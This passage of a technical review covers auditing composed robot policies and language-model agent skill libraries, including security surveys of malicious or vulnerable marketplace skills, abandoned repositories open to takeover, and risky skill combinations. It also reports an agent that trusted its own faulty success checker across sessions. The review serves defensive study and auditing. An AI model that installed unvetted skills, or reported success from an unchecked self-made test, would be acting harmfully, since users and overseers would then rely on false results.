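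They argue that any position in the region is a valid start for picking up the object. But being able to reach the object is only a physical precondition, and the learned policy may still fail from a position where a better policy would succeed.

Failures compound quickly over complete tasks. Kim and Choi estimate that the robot would finish a 14-step table-setting task about 10 per cent of the time and a 19-step tidying task about 2 per cent of the time. They multiplied the success rates of the separate subtasks, which assumes that each subtask starts from states as favourable as those in its own test, so their method can't detect a hand-off failure. The 2 per cent estimate also seems too high, because picking and placing five objects would alone give that figure ((0.78 × 0.60)⁵ ≈ 0.022). Including the nine drives, at 76 per cent each, would reduce it to about 0.2 per cent.

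A better test compares how a subroutine performs alone with how it performs inside the chain. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) reports both. It also trains each skill from saved states in which the previous skill ended successfully. This should make the hand-off more reliable, but it fits the skill to one predecessor, so the skill would need retesting with a new one.

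Other methods check for problems while planning or running a sequence of skills. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), each skill has a model that flags unfamiliar inputs, so a planner can avoid sequences that lead to them. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), each skill predicts its own effects in symbolic terms that a planner can use. These predictions could be wrong, and the paper treats whether they match what the robot does as a separate question to test.

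### When conditions change

A test result also depends on the test environment. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) applied the framework to a wheeled ground robot that had to drive around a building. Each subroutine could start within 3 metres of its intended starting point but had to end within 1 metre of its goal, which was the next subroutine's starting point. This left a margin for error at each hand-off.

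The researchers tested each subroutine 100 times in simulation. After they retrained one weak subroutine, the estimated success rates for the six on the route multiplied to about 0.951, just above the target of 0.95. There were only five failures across the six sets of 100 runs, so the true success rate could easily be nearer 0.90. Meeting the paper's required rates would not have guaranteed the target either, because they multiply to only 0.90 if all six subroutines run in a row.

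The chain worked on the real robot. The researchers then moved a barricade into the robot's path, and one subroutine's estimated success rate fell to zero. The high-level model selected a route around the other side of the building, which reused two old subroutines and needed four new ones. The new chain succeeded in all five runs in a more detailed simulation. At 95 per cent confidence, five successes in five runs rule out only success rates below about 55 per cent.

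The new chain failed on the real robot. One subroutine never reached the required heading, probably because the simulation did not capture how the robot turns on loose gravel. The researchers could see which subroutine had failed because the subroutines were separate. They changed its entry and exit headings so that it had to turn less sharply, then retrained it along with the subroutines before and after it, because each subroutine's exit conditions are tied to the next one's entry conditions.

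The revised chain worked consistently, but the repair changed the specification as well as the policy. That was reasonable here because the robot only had to reach its final goal. If the original heading had also mattered, for example to keep a camera pointed at a gate, the repaired subroutine would have met its new specification but failed at that task. An audit record should therefore include changes to the specification, and old test results for neighbouring subroutines should no longer count as valid.

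### Side effects that the specification leaves out

If a specification requires only that a robot reach the east door, a robot that knocks over a chair on the way still passes. The labyrinth agents had to avoid lava because touching it ended the attempt, but the same test would not have detected damage that let the agent continue. Delgrange and colleagues include the prohibition in the goal, so each policy must reach the exit without entering any state listed as bad.

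Some harms build up across subroutines. If each of twelve subroutines uses a tenth of the battery, each can pass a test that starts with a full battery, but a robot that runs them in sequence will stop after the tenth. Designers can prevent this by including the battery level in the entry and exit conditions, but only if they anticipate the problem.

Recent work also builds safety into how an agent chooses its options. De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, designed driving manoeuvres with built-in safety measures. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the combination of safety constraints and hierarchy "largely unexplored", and notes that one earlier method depends on handcrafted options and another on observing the full state.

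Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the probability that an entire option will run safely. Written rules give the probability that each single action is safe, and a learned estimator combines these over the option's length. If an option lasts five steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the option is safe with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. For an option o in state s, the estimate satisfies

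S(s, o) = E[ safe(s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × S(s′, o)) ]

Here safe(s, a) is the probability that action a is safe, and β(s′) is the probability that the option stops in the next state, s′. The agent learns S from experience, so it doesn't need a model of the environment. It then multiplies its preference for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

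One test of option-level safety checks used a simulated city where the agent had four options, each of which drives to the next junction in one direction. On one map, the agent had a 30 per cent chance at each step of having to repeat its last move, so braking near pedestrians could fail. Option-level checks reduced safety violations, compared with a method that checks only the next action, by 75 per cent when the agent learned the estimates during training and by 98 per cent when it had learned them beforehand.

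The rescaling makes unsafe options less likely but doesn't forbid them. If the agent was equally likely to choose either of two options before rescaling, and their estimated safety is 0.9 and 0.1, it still picks the dangerous one 10 per cent of the time. If both have a safety of 0.1, their probabilities don't change. An auditor would need to add a minimum safety level and a fallback for states where no option meets it.

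The hand-off problem also affects these estimates. On the map with forced repeats, an option's first step depends partly on the previous option's last move. The agent observes only its position and whether it is school time, so the estimate averages over the directions it might have come from. Ascari and colleagues wrote the options themselves and assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so the results don't show how well the method would work with learned options.

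The specification may also need testing. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees and LLMs* (2026) uses a logic solver to check the definitions of subtasks. One check requires that whenever the agent completes the whole task, it has met the subtask's completion condition at some point. Another requires that the agent can fail to meet that condition, which rules out a condition that is always true. These checks can expose a badly written condition for "door open", but they can't detect that the specification leaves out something relevant, such as the chair.

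## Surveys of skill libraries used by deployed agents

The subroutines in the previous section were trained policies, so someone had to write their specifications separately. Many agents built on language models now use subroutines that are folders of text and code. An auditor can list the folders, read them and compare versions without probes or segmentation. It is harder to check whether an agent that loads a folder behaves as the text specifies.

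### What a skill package contains

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, published in October 2025, introduced a common format for these folders, which it calls skills. One example is a skill that helps the model Claude fill in PDF forms. Claude could already understand PDFs but had limited ability to fill them in. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires one file, SKILL.md, which contains metadata followed by instructions. Scripts, reference documents and other files are optional.

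An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it receives only the name and description of each installed skill. It reads a skill's full instructions when a task seems to match the description, and opens or runs the skill's other files only if it needs them. This keeps most of the text out of the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in community collections, tallied source by source.

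### How far a skill resembles an option

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is its policy, and T is its termination condition. These match the three parts of an option. R is an interface that gives the skill's name, inputs and outputs, so that an agent or another skill can call it.

A SKILL.md package fits the definition of an option only loosely. The PDF skill includes a description of when to use it, but the model decides whether a request fits, so two models can have different initiation sets for the same file. The instructions don't list an action for every situation, and the model has to work out the rest. The required fields, name and description, don't include a stopping rule. The instructions can also stay in the context while the agent loads another skill, whereas an agent using call-and-return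 runs one option at a time.

A bundled script is closer to an ordinary subroutine, because it runs the same code whichever model calls it. The written part of a skill is more like an incomplete option, and the model supplies the rest.

### Skills written before the task

Li and colleagues measured how much skills written by people help on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its files and tools. The skills contained general expertise, not solutions to the test tasks. They raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, but the gain varied from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. With the same tasks and skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in one harness and 11.1 in another.

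In three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills before attempting each task, and it scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes did not open the skills they had written, that writing them took effort away from the task, and that some of the skills contained errors stated with confidence.

*FinSkillBench* (2026) likewise reports that skills written for a single financial task usually don't help, though it notes that they might do better if the agent could test and correct them over many episodes. In both studies the skills mostly restated information the model already had, so the results provide little evidence about subroutines learned from experience.

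### Libraries written from experience

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), an early study of learned libraries, examined LEGO-Prover, a system that saves lemmas from one mathematical proof for use in later ones. The study found no evidence that LEGO-Prover reused the lemmas directly, and the system's advantage over simply prompting the model disappeared when both had the same computing budget.

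More recent papers measure reuse in several ways. *SkillAny* (2026) covers an agent that uses websites, *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) follows an agent working in the image editor GIMP, and *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write programs to control robots.

| Source | Measure of reuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillAny* | Share of steps that call a learned skill, by type of website | 31–56% |
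| *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* | Attempts that fetch at least one skill | 82.4% |
| *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* | Fetched skills that came from another task | 43.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of a library's code skills that the final programs import | 16–21% |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of all uses that go to the most-used tenth of skills | 40–68% |

The GIMP agent had only 27 skills and consulted them constantly, while most of the robot agents' code went unused. None of these numbers shows that a skill helped. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* points out that a log records which skill the agent fetched but not whether the agent followed it.

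Wang and colleagues also ran controlled comparisons with five models on 330 simulated tasks in five families. Some agents carried a library from task to task, and others started each task with an empty one. Where a model succeeded 30 to 80 per cent of the time without a library, having one raised its success rate by 12 percentage points on average. The gain was 0.9 points where the model succeeded more often without a library, and 3 points where it succeeded less often.

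The contents of a skill library could matter more than having one. On the hardest family of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9 per cent with no library, 42.4 per cent with its own, 55.7 per cent with one written by Kimi-k3 and 60.6 per cent with one written by Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol had mostly saved routines for locating particular objects, while Kimi-k3 had saved general routines for gripping things.

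In one task, without the library, Kimi-k3's program failed to grasp a banana in all ten tests. With the library, a second program called a grasping skill from an earlier task and succeeded in all ten. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that skill, because the second program had access to the whole library. An experimenter could isolate it by removing only the grasping skill and repeating the run, which is much easier when skills are stored as files than when they are stored in shared network weights.

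Agents can also carry mistakes from one session into later ones. One robot agent wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly, and calibrated it on only sixteen episodes. The checker later reported success 699 times, and 91 per cent of those reports were wrong. The agent had saved the checker's result as a fact, and every later session relied on it. That run scored 4.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two runs with the same set-up but no checker. Someone reading the library could have understood the checker's code and still missed the problem.

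*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill library adds anything to plain memory, using sequences of 100 related tasks. Across two models and three subject areas, agents scored an average of 0.469 when they started each task afresh, 0.585 when they kept their earlier work and feedback, and 0.582 when they also maintained a skill library. Skills tended to help on tasks that required an exact answer and to hurt on open-ended ones. When an agent improves while building a library, most of the improvement may therefore come from remembering its earlier work and feedback.

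### Why two security surveys give such different rates

For skills from public marketplaces, a more basic question is whether they are safe to install. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They analysed 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and those with deleted repositories. A rule-based scanner and automated text filters picked out 12,847 candidates, and a language model read each in full. It confirmed at least one vulnerability in 8,126 skills, or 26.1 per cent of those analysed. High-severity findings, which Liu and colleagues regard as strong signs of malicious intent, appeared in 5.2 per cent.

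The larger figure includes careless code and excessive permissions as well as deliberate harm. It also includes security-testing tools, which do dangerous things by design. Excluding these tools lowers the rate to 24.8 per cent.

Two researchers checked the method by labelling 200 skills by hand. They judged 63 to be vulnerable. The method missed 11 of these and wrongly flagged 8 others. These errors roughly cancel out in the total, so the overall rate is more reliable than the result for any one skill. Liu and colleagues estimate that the true rate is between 23 and 30 per cent.

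The deleted repositories accounted for 7,353 skills, and their absence creates a survivorship bias because harmful skills are probably more likely to disappear. The surviving files do not show the high-severity rate among the missing skills. If it were double the measured rate, the combined rate would be about 6.2 per cent, and if it were ten times as high, about 14 per cent.

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined a larger collection of 238,180 skills in March 2026 and found that scanners disagree widely. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged between 3.8 and 41.9 per cent of skills, depending on the marketplace and the scanner. Among 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

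Holzbauer and colleagues then checked whether flagged skills made sense in the context of their software projects. They sampled skills that two scanners had both flagged and used a language model to compare each one with its repository's documentation and code. Only 15 of 2,887 skill-repository pairs (0.52 per cent) still looked suspicious. The paper's abstract gives that percentage without its denominator, so a reader could mistake it for the share of all 238,180 skills.

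The figures of 26.1 per cent and 0.52 per cent are compatible because the two surveys counted different things. Liu and colleagues, who reported the first figure, counted weaknesses among all the skills they analysed. Holzbauer and colleagues, who reported the second, started with flagged skills and counted those whose repositories looked suspicious. A careless skill in an honest project would count towards the first figure but not the second.

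The repository check read at most three code files per repository and only 100 lines of each. It also excluded ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest flag rates, because its skills have no GitHub repository for comparison. Two reviewers manually checked 18 repositories and judged them all benign, but with so small a sample, the suspicious share could still be as high as about 15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Still, the survey gives good reason to treat a scanner's alert as a prompt for further checking.

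Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that depended on abandoned repositories which someone else could take over. The same listing could later deliver different files, so an audit record should identify the exact files checked, not just their address.

### Compressing a skill without running it

Scanners look for known dangers. Another approach is to list everything a skill requires and check that an edit hasn't lost any of it. *SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills that agents keep revising. In the paper's tests, five rounds of revision made skills roughly three to seven times as long, partly because agents repeated the same rules in several places.

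SkillZip treats a skill as a typed contract, a structured list that keeps different kinds of requirement apart. The contract has six parts: when to use the skill, the order of its steps, how to call its tools, which rules apply where, what the output must contain, and any supporting examples. A language model extracts these from the text and cites the passage behind each one. An optimiser then minimises

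L(K) + L(R | K)

while keeping every extracted requirement. L is length in tokens, K is the set of shared rules and procedures, and R contains exceptions and anything else that K doesn't cover. Unlike LOVE's formula, this one includes the cost of storing the shared parts.

If a ten-token rule against overwriting the input file appears in each of three branches of a procedure, SkillZip can move it above the branches, reducing 30 tokens to about 10. If the rule applies to only two of the branches, SkillZip can't simply move it, because that would impose it on the third. SkillZip leaves passages unchanged when the language model can't interpret them confidently.

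This method protects a rule for a rare situation even if no test task triggers it. But the guarantee covers only what the language model extracted, so a requirement that it misread could be lost. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove a model will behave the same way with the new wording. They tested the compressed skills, which were 31.2 per cent shorter on average, on three models and three benchmarks. The mean score was 0.577, compared with 0.570 before compression. Scores rose in five of the nine combinations and fell in four, by at most 0.025.

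Less constrained rewriting can make skills worse. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) compares original skills with versions that a model rewrote without feedback, running each task sixteen times. The agent solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skill but never with the rewritten one. The reverse was true for only 2 tasks.

Preserving a contract also preserves any errors in it. If the robot agent had passed its notes through SkillZip, the advice to trust the faulty checker would have counted as a requirement like any other. *SkillZip Pro* (2026) moves rules repeated across files into shared modules, so a mistake in one module could affect every file that uses it.

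### What else an audit has to record

Some problems appear only when an auditor compares the parts of a skill or considers several skills together. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes an auditing system that compares a skill's documented capabilities with what its code can do. It also looks for skills that seem harmless alone but create a risk in combination. The paper's collection of 2,500 skills contains about 3.1 million possible pairs, too many to run one by one. The system therefore labels each skill's capabilities and searches for risky combinations of labels, so it can miss dangers the labels don't capture.

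Skills can interfere with one another even when none of them is malicious. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work in which agents with larger libraries made errors in choosing which skill to use. Li and colleagues found that bundles of at most three modules helped more than larger ones. A skill that works well alone may therefore fail once an agent has many others to choose from.

The guarantees for trained policies assume that a subroutine uses only what it has observed since it started. Language-model agents routinely break that assumption, because their context can include earlier work and the instructions of other skills. A specification for the PDF skill would need to state the model, the harness, the other skills that may be loaded, the forms the skill must fill in and how often it must succeed. If any of these changes, the auditor should repeat the test, even if the skill's files have not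 changed.
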